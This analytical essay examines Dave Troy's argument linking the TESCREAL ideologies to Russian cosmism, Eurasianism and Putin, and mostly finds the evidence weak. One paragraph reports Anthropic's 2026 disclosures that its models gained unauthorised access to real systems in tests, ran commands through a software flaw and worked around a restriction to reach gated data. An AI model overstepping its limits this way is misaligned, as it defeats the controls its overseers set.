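# Dave Troy's argument linking TESCREAL to Russian cosmism

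## What do TESCREAL and Russian cosmism mean?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it for what they regard as one connected movement, which they say drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In *Understanding TESCREAL*, a May 2023 column for The Washington Spectator, the writer Dave Troy took "cosmism" to mean the ideas of the Russian thinkers Nikolai Fyodorov, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Vladimir Vernadsky. He concluded that the whole bundle aligns with Vladimir Putin's agenda and with Eurasianism, the doctrine that Russia is a distinct civilisation, opposed to the liberal West and entitled to lead its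 region. His first step is disputable because Gebru and Torres meant a different cosmism, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010. Some critics also doubt that the seven ideologies form a movement at all.

### The seven ideologies

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for instance through genetic engineering, brain implants or life extension. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote it. Transhumanism's first organised form was extropianism, a libertarian movement that grew up around the Extropy Institute, which Max More co-founded in 1988. Members used "extropy" to mean an imagined opposite of entropy, in which intelligence, order and vitality grow without limit. In an interview for Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres said that Ayn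 Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* was on the movement's official reading list.

Singularitarians expect a break in history that they call the Singularity. In the most influential version, an AI system becomes good enough to improve its own design, each improved system does the same, and machine intelligence soon far exceeds human intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil predicts this for 2045. Cosmism, as Gebru and Torres use the term, goes further. In Goertzel's programme, humans merge with machines, upload their minds and eventually re-engineer the universe.

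Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has little to do with rationalism in philosophy, a theory about where knowledge comes from. Its members try to improve their own reasoning by using probability theory and studying bias, and many of them came to think that AI was the most important thing to reason about. Effective altruists take a similar approach to doing good. In a definition that appears in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), William MacAskill, who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes using "evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximize the good" that a given amount of resources can do.

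Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. MacAskill's definition, which *The History of AI Rights Research* also quotes, makes improving the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time". Plenty of people could agree with that, because "a" leaves room for other priorities. Torres mostly has in mind a stronger version based on arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^58 digital people living in simulations. If all of them count, a tiny change in their chances of existing outweighs almost anything one could do for people alive now.

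### How the acronym arose

Gebru began with eugenics, and the TESCREAL label came later. Torres recalls in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a defence of the term on LessWrong, that Gebru started their collaboration in late 2022, wanting a paper on how eugenic thought had shaped the effort to build AGI. By mid-February 2023 she was making the argument in public. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), which does not mention the acronym, reported a talk to about 150 people in which she traced AGI to "first wave eugenics" and criticised transhumanism for ranking humans.

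At *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live event that Truthdig held on 28 July 2023, Torres said the acronym arose from the difficulty of writing about people like Bostrom. Bostrom is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, anticipates the Singularity, is a colleague of Goertzel's, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. The draft had to repeat the list every time it introduced such a person, and Gebru complained that they could never get to their point, so Torres combined the initials.

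Torres introduced the term publicly in a thread in March 2023. Troy's column followed in May, before Torres had published a long explanation of the acronym. That explanation came in June, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the finished paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024. In the June article, Torres cited Troy's column as a sign that the word was spreading but did not comment on his account of cosmism. Gebru and Torres also discussed the acronym on Troy's podcast, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded.

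The paper traces the movement to what DAIR calls "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Torres explained the steps at the Truthdig event. First-wave eugenicists wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and everyone else to have fewer, so that the population would change over many generations. The second wave began in the 1970s with genetic engineering, which offered the prospect of altering people directly. Transhumanism belongs to both waves. Some first-wave eugenicists had already asked why they should stop at the best possible version of humanity when they might create something superior to it, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s that ambition was combined with the newer methods. The biologist Julian Huxley is the clearest personal link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president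 of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

Huxley's two roles are well documented, but on their own they show little about people who joined a transhumanist mailing list some thirty years after he popularised the word, so the argument also relies on later cases. Torres points to a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list, for which he has since partly apologised, and to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom worried that less intelligent people might outbreed more intelligent ones and so endanger civilisation. How far such cases implicate the other six ideologies is debatable. What matters more for Troy's argument is that this genealogy begins in Britain and the United States and has no Russian branch. It is still the standard account. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, repeats the eugenics genealogy and lists the same seven ideologies.

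### The Russian cosmists

"Russian cosmism" is a name later given to a scattered set of thinkers, beginning with Fyodorov, who wrote about conquering death, settling space or guiding evolution.

Fyodorov (also spelled Fedorov) was a nineteenth-century librarian who thought the duty to care for the sick extended to curing death itself. P2P Foundation's *Russian Cosmism* summarises his view as an obligation to do this through science and technology. He thought a cure that saved only the living would be unjust to everyone who had already died, so the dead had to be brought back to life too. He called this work the "common task" and thought it should unite humanity. e-flux, an art journal that has published a good deal on the cosmists, describes the intended result as an "eternal church-museum" of resurrected ancestors.

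If people stopped dying and all past generations returned to life, the Earth would run out of room. According to an essay in Alienocene (2019), the cosmists' answer was to travel outward and populate the cosmos. Settling other worlds thus followed from an obligation to their ancestors.

Tsiolkovsky studied in Fyodorov's library as a young man and went on to work out the mathematics of spaceflight. His best-known result, the rocket equation, says how much speed a rocket can gain:

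Δv = v_e · ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v_e is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ its mass once the fuel is gone. Because of the logarithm, each further gain in speed takes a disproportionate amount of fuel, which is the basic reason leaving the Earth is hard. The equation does not depend on cosmist ideas about raising the dead. An engineer can draw heavily on Tsiolkovsky's rocketry without being influenced by his philosophy, so using his rocketry is weak evidence of that influence.

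Vernadsky, a geochemist, thought the Earth had developed in stages. Life had transformed the planet's surface and made a biosphere. Human thought and labour were now transforming the biosphere in turn, and he called the stage that would result the noosphere, from the Greek for mind. Troy glosses this as the Earth developing "a kind of 'global brain'", which makes it sound like a single thinking organ. The idea is closer to a geological claim that human reason is one more force shaping the planet, and it does not depend on resurrection or space travel.

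The three men Troy groups together were a religious moralist, a rocket theorist and an earth scientist. e-flux also includes Alexander Bogdanov, an early Bolshevik leader who experimented with blood transfusions as a means of rejuvenation, and Alexander Chizhevsky, who looked for connections between sunspots and human political behaviour. George M. Young's history *The Russian Cosmists* (2012) covers both religious and scientific thinkers, and e-flux's *No Man's Space* notes that it has to address whether such diverse ideas form a unified doctrine. Troy fairly calls cosmism "a set of ideologies", but this variety also means that showing someone's interest in one of these men, such as Vernadsky, does not show an interest in the others, such as Fyodorov.

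### Which cosmism the C stands for

Modern cosmism is based on Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). In the passages Torres quotes in the June Truthdig article, Goertzel predicts that "humans will merge with technology", that mind uploading will make an indefinite lifespan available "to those who choose to leave biology behind", and that science will eventually deliver "most of the promises of religions".

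Goertzel's cosmism resembles Fyodorov's in seeking an end to death and a future in space, and in giving science the role of faith. But the two differ greatly. Fyodorov saw immortality as a duty that everyone owes to everyone, above all to the dead, and he wanted to bring the ancestors back. Goertzel treats it as an option for individuals who want it, and he expects many uploaded minds to prefer living in virtual worlds. Definitions of modern cosmism also vary. Torres calls it "transhumanism on steroids", whereas Ken Goffman and Jay Cornell, in a definition that *Tales of the Turing Church* reproduces, call it "a sort of philosophically laid-back version of transhumanism" that doesn't require a commitment to AGI or uploading.

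Gebru and Torres have been fairly clear that by cosmism they mean Goertzel's modern version. At the Truthdig event, Torres granted that cosmism goes back to the Russians of the late nineteenth century but said "we're really focused on the modern form". Gebru said "I didn't know what Cosmism was" until the two of them read an early book on AGI by Goertzel and a collaborator, after which she read his manifesto. She was struck by how direct the connection was, since a man who had helped to give AGI its name also wanted it to produce successors to humanity. The C is in the acronym because of that connection to AGI, the subject of their paper, and it would lose the connection if it referred to Fyodorov's cosmism instead.

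The paper seems to make the same distinction. Globaia, which has published a digest of it, dates the birth of cosmism to 2010 and lists only Goertzel under it. The same digest traces transhumanism to Huxley in 1957, so it does not omit earlier figures as a rule. Globaia simplified its definitions for a general audience, however, so an omission there is weaker evidence than one in the paper would be. Torres's June article, which is long and in Torres's own words, also explains the C through Goertzel alone and mentions no Russian cosmist.

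The order of the letters also suggests that the C does not stand for Fyodorov's ideas. Torres wrote that the letters run in roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared "over the past three and a half decades", and described the bundle as a single entity stretching from the late 1980s to the present. Fyodorov died in 1903, so if the C stood for his ideas, it would have to come first, and the bundle would be about a century older than Torres says.

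Troy's Russian connection does have some basis. The two cosmisms share a name, and the publicity text for Goertzel's book, reproduced in *Book Review* (Prisco, 2010), credits the term to Tsiolkovsky and other Russians and promises it "a new twist". Torres told Tribune in 2025 that cosmism has "an original form and then a modern form", and that the original was about colonising space and bodily resurrection. But in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres's candidates for the deeper roots of the bundle are the "Californian ideology" that Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described in 1995, then capitalism, then Baconianism, Francis Bacon's programme of mastering nature through science. A line of influence from Fyodorov to Silicon Valley could still exist, but it would need separate evidence because the acronym provides none.

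## What did Dave Troy argue?

Troy is a technology entrepreneur who turned to journalism. In *The Wide Angle*, the piece that opened his Washington Spectator column in autumn 2022, he says he studied history and computer science, started and sold several companies, and has analysed social media data since 2007. The Spectator offered him the column after publishing *Paranoia on Parade*, his long investigation into the background of the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

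### The argument before the acronym

That first column already contained most of the Russian half of Troy's argument, some months before the term TESCREAL became public. Troy wrote that Putin was confronting the West by backing royalist and separatist networks abroad and by putting Vernadsky's ideas into practice. In Troy's account, Putin wants the noosphere to replace the system of sovereign states that dates from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. He also seems to be offering his autocratic allies "noocracy", or rule by the wise, as an alternative to liberal democracy.

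Troy cited three things in support. He used a 2020 report by the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, for the point that the noosphere is a fairly well-known idea in Russia. He noted that the Russia scholar Marlène Laruelle devoted the first chapter of her 2018 book *Russian Nationalism* to Russian cosmism. He also noted that Putin's chief of staff, Anton Vaino, claims to have invented a "nooscope", a device for measuring global consciousness. This evidence concerns the idea's standing in Russia, or one official's interest in it. Troy supported his claim that Putin himself is pursuing the noosphere only with unspecified "artifacts in the information warfare theater" and the promise of a future investigation.

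The same column calls Elon Musk "a proxy voice for the Kremlin" because Musk had suggested that Ukraine compromise or risk nuclear war, but it does not connect him with cosmism. In 2022, then, Troy described a Kremlin that believed in the noosphere and a technology billionaire who repeated its talking points, but he had no shared ideology to link them. The acronym TESCREAL provided that link by including the word "cosmism" in a list of Silicon Valley's beliefs.

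### The premises

In *Understanding TESCREAL*, Troy sets out to explain why an industry with a progressive reputation has produced prominent people whose views are "actively merging with right-leaning political movements". Most of the column briefly describes the seven ideologies. His argument about Russia takes up perhaps a dozen sentences scattered through the piece, so the reader has to assemble it.

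Troy's argument starts with the C in TESCREAL, which he reads as Russian cosmism. He names no source for this reading and does not indicate that Gebru and Torres had Goertzel's modern cosmist programme in mind.

He then links cosmism to the technology world in two ways. Tsiolkovsky, he writes, "deeply influenced Elon Musk", and longtermism came from "mixing ideas from Russian Cosmism and E.A." (effective altruism). He asserts both without quoting Musk on Tsiolkovsky or naming a longtermist who had read any of the Russians. The claim about longtermism is bolder, because it would make Russian thought a source of MacAskill's and Bostrom's philosophy, but Troy describes only a resemblance between the two movements. The cosmists wanted to settle space, and longtermists, as he portrays them, want to fill it with minds, including machine minds running on server farms made of "computronium", a hypothetical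 programmable matter.

The Russian side has somewhat better support. Troy reports that Laruelle found cosmism "so fundamental to Russian nationalism" that she made it the subject of her first chapter, and hers is the only scholarly work on Russia that he names. But he relies on the chapter's position in the book and doesn't report any of Laruelle's arguments in it. Troy also writes that Vernadsky's noosphere has "deeply influenced" Vaino, and refers readers to earlier instalments of his own column. In the autumn 2022 instalment, the evidence is the nooscope, which Vaino claims to have built. He has therefore presumably thought about the noosphere, so Troy's statement has some basis. Troy doesn't say how deep the influence goes or whether it affects anything Vaino does at work.

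Troy's last premise is that TESCREAL proponents have an authoritarian "ends justify the means" mindset, because they believe that anyone who resists their demands will extinguish billions of potential future beings. He infers this from longtermist arithmetic and quotes no proponent who reasons this way. He hedges the claim a few paragraphs later, writing that the ideologies "tend to" advance an illiberal agenda and urging scrutiny "especially in cases where that's demonstrably true".

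### From the premises to Eurasianism

Troy concludes that "it's difficult not to see the TESCREAL ideologies as integral to the Eurasianist worldview". He reasons that information warfare is increasingly aimed at splitting the world into opposed camps: Eurasian against Atlanticist, traditionalist against "woke", and hard currency against fiat money (money not backed by gold or another commodity).

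Even if every premise about influence is true, Russian cosmism would only have influenced two groups, one in the Kremlin and one in California. That wouldn't make them allies, let alone parts of one worldview. Hegel influenced both Marxists and defenders of the Prussian state. To justify the word "integral", Troy would need evidence that the two groups work together, or that Eurasianists depend on transhumanist or longtermist ideas, and there is no such evidence in his list of opposed camps. It's also unclear which camp some of the seven TESCREAL ideologies would belong in, since people who hope to upload their minds are unlikely to be traditionalists.

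In the column's next paragraph, Troy moves from "integral" to "alignment", inviting readers to judge these ideologies by their "alignment with Eurasianism and Putin's agenda". This is a much weaker claim, because two groups can want the same outcome by coincidence or for opposite reasons. It is easier to defend, but it no longer depends on cosmism, since Musk's remarks on Ukraine might have suited Putin even if Fyodorov had never lived.

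Troy grants that combining complex ideologies into a bundle might seem "dangerously reductive", and answers with the sentence about opposed camps. A blogger who went through the column point by point in *Against TESCREALISM* took him to mean that if others are being reductive, he can be too. That reading seems uncharitable. Troy more likely meant that the information war is already pushing these currents onto one side, so an analyst who insists on keeping them apart will miss the shift. However, he gives no example of this happening.

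He also writes that he "independently identified these overlaps over the last few years". His autumn 2022 column, written well before the acronym appeared, supports this claim for Putin, Vernadsky and the noosphere, but it contains nothing on transhumanism, effective altruism or longtermism. Troy had also interviewed Torres on his podcast in 2022, so that conversation may have influenced his view of how those movements overlap.

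### How the column describes the movements

Troy introduces rationalism as an "established philosophical idea", the view that knowledge should come from and be grounded in reason, and says it has "spawned communities of practice" such as LessWrong. This misidentifies the community's origins. Philosophical rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz held that reason can provide important knowledge without the senses. People on LessWrong focus on adjusting their beliefs to fit the evidence, which puts them closer to the empiricists whom Descartes's followers opposed. The mistake does little to weaken Troy's argument about Russia, but he makes the same one with cosmism. In both cases, he connects a modern use of a name to the older doctrine with that name.

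Troy adds that some rationalist communities have shown signs of "cultish behavior and mind control", according to former members. The blogger found that the column's link led to an account of Leverage Research, a group of roughly twenty people. That group's troubles may be real, but they could still be poor evidence about a movement of thousands.

Troy is mostly joking about effective altruism. He compares it to putting Ayn Rand in charge of a homeless services programme, and describes its adherents as people who would pass over a freezing person and direct resources to those likely to have a long-term impact on the world. *Against TESCREALISM* fairly replies that effective altruists who work on global health overwhelmingly give money or medicine to the poorest people alive, and that Rand's followers detest them for it. The blogger suspects that Troy had half-remembered an argument from the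 philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis on longtermism. The comparison to Rand would have suited the Extropians, whose reading list included her.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is a strange choice as one of the column's two leading examples of the turn to the right. The blogger points out that Bankman-Fried gave millions of dollars to Democratic politicians and described himself as left of centre. Troy offers no evidence of right-wing politics.

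According to Troy, Eliezer Yudkowsky believes "that we should bomb data centers" to stop the advance of AI. Yudkowsky did write about bombing them in a March 2023 article in TIME, but Troy leaves out who would do it and when. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, under international agreements, with governments tracking every specialised AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He was proposing that states use military force as a last resort to enforce a treaty, though Troy's wording alone might suggest sabotage.

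The blogger overcorrects here. He accuses Troy of portraying Yudkowsky as "pro-terrorism", a word Troy never uses, and describes the proposal as fairly standard enforcement of an international agreement. Yudkowsky doesn't think it is standard. In a note added two days after publication, he accepted that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and called a declared intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". The nearest precedent he could offer was Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor.

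Troy includes Yudkowsky in the column because he regards fear of AI as part of the TESCREAL outlook. Troy writes that such fears "originate in science fiction", that there is "no empirical evidence" for them, and that the biggest risk from AI at the time was that alarmists would use these fears to push through sweeping policy reforms. The blogger replied that nobody could have observed a superintelligence, since none existed. He said the case for fearing AI rested instead on instrumental convergence, the argument that a very capable system, whatever its goal, will probably do better with more resources and fewer people able to stop it.

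"No empirical evidence" was a strong claim in 2023, and it has aged badly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around a restriction to reach gated data. These incidents are far from human extinction, but they are evidence that capable systems sometimes get past the limits people set for them, which was one of the alarmists' worries.

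### What Troy has claimed since

A few weeks after the column, Troy interviewed both inventors of the acronym on his podcast, Dave Troy Presents. The episode, *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres*, came out on 14 June 2023. Its description introduces the guests as critics of AI "doomerism" who trace these ideas back to eugenics. It also connects TESCREAL to earlier topics in the series, including Russian cosmism, so the show presented the Russian link as part of the subject. DAIR, Gebru's institute, lists the episode under "TESCREAL 101". This recommends the interview as an introduction, but it is weak evidence that DAIR agrees with Troy about Eurasianism.

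Troy's claims about Musk have grown considerably. In 2023 he described Musk as influenced by Tsiolkovsky. By late 2024, in *“Project Russia,” Unknown in the West, Reveals Putin's Playbook*, he wrote that Putin had captured the US presidency "through his proxies Donald Trump and Elon Musk", and that Musk "appears to be Putin's point person in the United States". His evidence is that Musk had brought up "American Bankruptcy" at least 25 times since March of that year, which Troy connects with a Russian aim of destroying the dollar, though many Americans voice concern about the national debt without any Russian influence.

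"Project Russia" is a series of books published in Russia between 2005 and 2010, at first anonymously. In Troy's summary, their authors regard democracy as decadent and beyond repair, look forward to a "controlled global collapse", and want a supranational state under a "Prince-Monk", with a single world religion. Troy reports that the Kremlin is widely believed to have commissioned the books. His column on them doesn't mention cosmism, the noosphere or TESCREAL, and the programme he describes has little in common with Fyodorov's ideas. The one passage he quotes about space is a sarcastic question about whether the rest of humanity is supposed to live on the resources of Mars while rich countries consume the Earth's.

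The connection to cosmism came later, in a June 2025 conversation about the books between Troy and Jason Pack, host of the Disorder podcast. According to its chapter list, Dave Troy Presents' *Project Russia and the Future of Western Democracy with Jason Pack* (2025) spends about nine of its 57 minutes on Russian cosmism, its influence on modern technology and its relation to libertarian ideologies. RUSI's *Could Project Russia Destroy the West?*, a page from the British defence think tank where Pack is an associate fellow, also advertises an account of how these ideas "intersect with Silicon Valley futurism".

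Troy also publishes and edits a news site, America 2.0, which has taken the noosphere further than his columns did. Its early 2025 article *What's “Love” Got to Do with Putin's Policy Agenda?* presents the noosphere as "a basis for" Putin's policy agenda and dates his enthusiasm to at least 2000, when he promoted the idea as a basis for sustainable development. Much of the rest of the article's argument relies on shared vocabulary. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who helped develop the idea of the noosphere, believed that love would drive humanity towards a shared consciousness, and Putin, Trump and Musk all talk about love. Musk also wore an omega-shaped amulet to a UFC fight in November 2024, which the site interprets as a reference to the Omega Point, Teilhard's name for the end of that process. That may be right, but omega is a common symbol, and politicians have long talked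 about love. The article concedes that it is "impossible to know" what motivates each man's use of the word.

Some of Troy's claims have not grown stronger over time. America 2.0's *How to Understand America's Failure*, which appeared soon after Trump's Oval Office confrontation with Volodymyr Zelenskyy in early 2025, offers thirteen "lenses" on the country's crisis. It begins with the claim that Russia has captured the presidency, which is as far-reaching as any Troy has made, but it also warns against "mastermind syndrome", the belief that one powerful set of forces controls events. The sixth lens is "TESCREAL and Russian Cosmism", which the site says has encouraged "ends justify the means" arguments for space travel and against democracy, but has lost some ground since Bankman-Fried went to prison. Eurasianism is the seventh lens, and the site doesn't describe TESCREAL as integral to it.

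## Does the evidence link Russian cosmism to Silicon Valley and the Kremlin?

Troy claims that Silicon Valley's ideas resemble Russian cosmism, that they partly come from it, and that the people who hold them are on the Kremlin's side. Comparing texts is enough to show a resemblance. Showing influence requires a route, such as a technologist who read the Russian cosmists or learned from someone who had, and some sign that this changed what the technologist thought. Showing political alignment requires evidence of present conduct, such as shared aims, money or joint projects, since two groups can work together without having read any of the same books.

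Fyodorov wanted to defeat death and settle space, and several technology billionaires fund work on both. This resemblance is much easier to show than cosmist influence on the billionaires or their alignment with the Kremlin.

### Goertzel's debt to the Russians

Goertzel uses the Russians' term in his title. In a two-page history of the term, he traces it to the Russian cosmists of the mid-nineteenth century and calls Tsiolkovsky the most famous of them. The history takes its description of Tsiolkovsky from Wikipedia and doesn't mention Fyodorov. Goertzel finds the Russians' views broadly "harmonious" with his own, but says he is "largely ignoring the particulars" of how others had used the term. He chose it "basically for lack of a better one", because "transhumanism" put the focus on humanity and "futurism" was too broad.

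Goertzel seems to have had his philosophy before he had a name for it. He says its basic theme took hold of him between the ages of six and nine, when he was reading science fiction and books on Asian history and the Buddha. A few years later he read P. D. Ouspensky, a Russian writer on mysticism who isn't one of the three cosmists Troy names.

The book has two better leads. Goertzel dedicates it to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist he worked with in New Jersey around the turn of the century. They talked about AI and immortality, and Goertzel writes that he had "rarely met anyone more Cosmist in their attitudes". So he did learn from a Soviet scientist with similar hopes, although he adds that they never explicitly discussed cosmism.

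The other lead is a list of ten "Cosmist convictions", which Goertzel adapted from one by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco. It includes the prediction that people will eventually "resurrect the dead" by copying them into the future, which is much closer to Fyodorov than anything in Goertzel's history of the word. Prisco is also one of the transhumanists who openly acknowledge the cosmists' influence, according to Mark Coeckelbergh's 2025 review of *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, a history of cosmism by the French philosopher Michel Eltchaninoff. Fyodorov's most distinctive idea therefore probably reached modern cosmism through Prisco. This supports part of Troy's argument, but influence on one manifesto doesn't make Fyodorov a source of effective altruism or longtermism.

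### Musk and Tsiolkovsky

Eltchaninoff, like Troy, presents Musk as an heir of the cosmists. The evidence Coeckelbergh mentions is Musk's plans for space, his brain-implant company Neuralink, and the fact that he "has quoted Tsiolkovsky".

Quoting Tsiolkovsky is weak evidence, because people who work on spaceflight often do. NASA's short biography, *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovsky*, includes his best-known line, that Earth is the cradle of humanity but nobody can stay in the cradle forever. The European Space Agency also quotes it and dates it to a letter of 1911 (ESA 2003). Musk has also pointed to other inspirations. Mike Brown's *SpaceX*, an article for Inverse, reports a post in which Musk compared Mars to Terminus, the remote colony in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

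Eltchaninoff also notes that Musk once visited Russia and asks, "Did he meet any Cosmists then?" In *The pseudo-metaphysics of Russian Cosmism*, Georgetown CERES's 2023 review of the book, Nigel Li calls such suggestions "wild conjectures". That seems right, because Eltchaninoff wouldn't need to ask if such a meeting were known.

Even a proven debt to Tsiolkovsky might not show a debt to Fyodorov. In the posthumously published version of his autobiography, Tsiolkovsky met Fyodorov at a Moscow library as a teenager. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, checked the handwritten original and found that Tsiolkovsky had only "noticed" Fyodorov there. They probably never spoke. Tsiolkovsky didn't mention Fyodorov anywhere else in his writings, and he credited Jules Verne with first making him think about rockets. Siddiqi thinks the legend that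 Fyodorov inspired his interest in space probably began with a newspaper article in 1971.

*A New Cosmist Moment*, Gelland's 2023 essay for Palladium magazine, still repeats the legend that Fyodorov took "the place of university professors" in the young Tsiolkovsky's education. If Siddiqi is right, the best-documented thing Musk and Tsiolkovsky share is a love of science fiction.

### The hot tubs at Esalen

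The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff made a version of Troy's claim about Silicon Valley six years earlier. Rushkoff (2017), in *The Russians aren't coming to Silicon Valley, they're already here*, wrote that transhumanist hopes are "cribbed from a little-known line of esoteric Russian philosophy". Unlike Troy, he gave a time and place for the exchange, the 1980s at the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the Californian coast. Soviet and American scientists and spiritual teachers met there for informal talks later called Track Two diplomacy. Rushkoff had spoken to participants, including Willis Harman of the Stanford Research Institute, and describes "highly psychedelic hot tub sessions" in which the Americans absorbed the cosmist idea of an immortal proletariat.

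This is the most concrete channel anyone has proposed. The recollections are good evidence that the meetings happened and that the talk was strange. But Rushkoff also uses the meetings to explain Google's interest in AI, even though Google didn't exist until 1998 and he doesn't place Ray Kurzweil or anyone else from Google in the hot tub. Americans could also hear about defeating death before the Soviet visitors came. Robert Ettinger was already proposing in the 1960s that people freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

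Eltchaninoff's answer about Ettinger is that his family came from Russia. He also points out that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was born there, though Brin left at the age of six. Ancestry is not evidence of what someone read. Coeckelbergh, who is sympathetic to the project, finds the book's treatment of Western transhumanism "underdeveloped".

Eltchaninoff's stronger evidence is the references to cosmism that he finds in the work of Kurzweil and the Extropian Max More. Still, a writer can mention a forerunner without having learned anything from him, and transhumanists have claimed many forerunners. Bostrom's "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) begins with the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and goes on to Pico della Mirandola, Francis Bacon and the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane, J. D. Bernal and Julian Huxley. Transhumanists could have taken the idea of living forever from many sources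 other than cosmism.

Taylor Genovese, in *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism* (2026), knows the Russian material well and sees strong parallels. One is between Bogdanov, the Bolshevik who experimented with blood transfusions, and Ambrosia, an American company that charged between $8,000 and $12,000 for infusions of young blood. Bogdanov wanted the young and the old to exchange blood as comrades, and he hoped the practice would be a bodily shortcut to socialism. Genovese calls Ambrosia's business an inversion of that vision, so the shared technique is weak evidence of shared politics.

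Genovese also says he "will not be claiming a direct connection" between Fyodorov and American capitalists. This is hard to reconcile with his opening, where he promises to show that Fyodorov's ideas "motivate much of our techno-capitalist present". Ideas can motivate people only if they reach them, directly or indirectly. I think the disclaimer is the more careful statement.

### A tradition with a late birthday

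Some historians doubt that "Russian cosmism" ever existed as a tradition that could be passed on. The German scholar Michael Hagemeister, whose 1989 book on Fyodorov was the first major Western study of Russian cosmism, denies that cosmism was an original trend in Russian thought. According to *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, he regards it as an ideology that combines pseudoscience, occultism, theosophy and panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind.

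The dates support Siddiqi's view that Russian cosmism is a "constructed history", in which later admirers treated similarities between scattered writers as proof that they had belonged to one movement. Participants in a series of conferences on Tsiolkovsky first identified the cosmists as a group in the late 1960s, according to *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*. The phrase "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print in 1970, in an encyclopedia entry on Vernadsky. A circle around the philosopher Svetlana Semenova took it up later that decade, and in the 1990s it grew into a full intellectual movement.

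Others defend the grouping. In an account published by e-flux, cosmism is a "family of ideas" with scientific and religious branches, and it includes religious philosophers such as Vladimir Solovyov and Nikolai Berdyaev. Grouping thinkers after the fact is legitimate, and historians do it often, but the broader the group, the less a link to one member shows about a link to cosmism as a whole.

Some of the resemblances may also come from sources outside Russia. Tsiolkovsky and Goertzel both embraced panpsychism, for example, but Tsiolkovsky drew on the German thinkers Gustav Fechner and Ernst Haeckel, while Goertzel supports the idea with a line from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Tsiolkovsky also wanted "defective" people to stop having children and called for the extinction of what he considered the lowest races. This part of his thought is the closest to what Gebru and Torres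 criticise in TESCREAL, but Siddiqi connects it with eugenic ideas then fashionable in Western Europe and America, so the influence here seems to have run from the West to Russia.

### Cosmism among Russian nationalists

Troy could have given much stronger evidence for the Russian side of his argument. In the chapter he cites, Laruelle calls cosmism "a critical cornerstone of post-Soviet nationalist repertoires". Her reasons are that Fyodorov considered autocracy the height of a people's political maturity, thought Russia's expansion across Asia foreshadowed its conquest of the cosmos, and saw the army as a model for humanity's collective work. In the 1920s, émigré followers of Fyodorov around Nikolai Setnitsky in Harbin, Manchuria, also played a key part in the left wing of the Eurasianist movement.

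The cosmism Laruelle describes would appal most libertarians, however, since nobody may refuse to join in the common task.

Cosmism and Eurasianism also began as separate movements. Terbish (2022), in *State Ideology, Science, and Pseudoscience in Russia*, describes them as rivals that each claimed to be a universal science. Cosmists started from humanity's power over nature, while Eurasianists started from geography's power over humanity. The Soviet historian Lev Gumilyov later connected the two. He argued that cosmic rays give some peoples an energy he called "passionarity", which drives their leaders to found nations and civilisations, and that the Soviet Union had plenty of it while the West was running out. Gumilyov took this partly from the cosmists Vernadsky and Chizhevsky, and the far-right philosopher Alexander Dugin built on Gumilyov, so there is a documented line from two cosmists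 to modern Eurasianism. As Genovese notes, though, Vernadsky and Chizhevsky meant their ideas to apply to all humanity, and Gumilyov and Dugin used them for nationalist ends.

The government of Kalmykia, a small republic in Russia, tried to build an official ideology out of cosmism and Eurasianism. Kirsan Ilyumzhinov, who became its president in 1993, hired a state secretary for ideology who claimed to be in contact with aliens. Ilyumzhinov later said that aliens had abducted him on a business trip to Moscow. Terbish judges the ideological experiment unsuccessful.

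### The noosphere in the Kremlin

The evidence about Putin's own circle is thinner. Vaino's "nooscope" comes from a 2012 article in a Russian journal of economics and law. According to The Moscow Times' *The Weird Science and New Kremlin Chief of Staff*, the device is supposed to use "spatial scanners" and register "the unseen". One of Vaino's co-authors, Viktor Sarayev, told the BBC that it scans transactions between people, things and money, which sounds more like market surveillance than mysticism.

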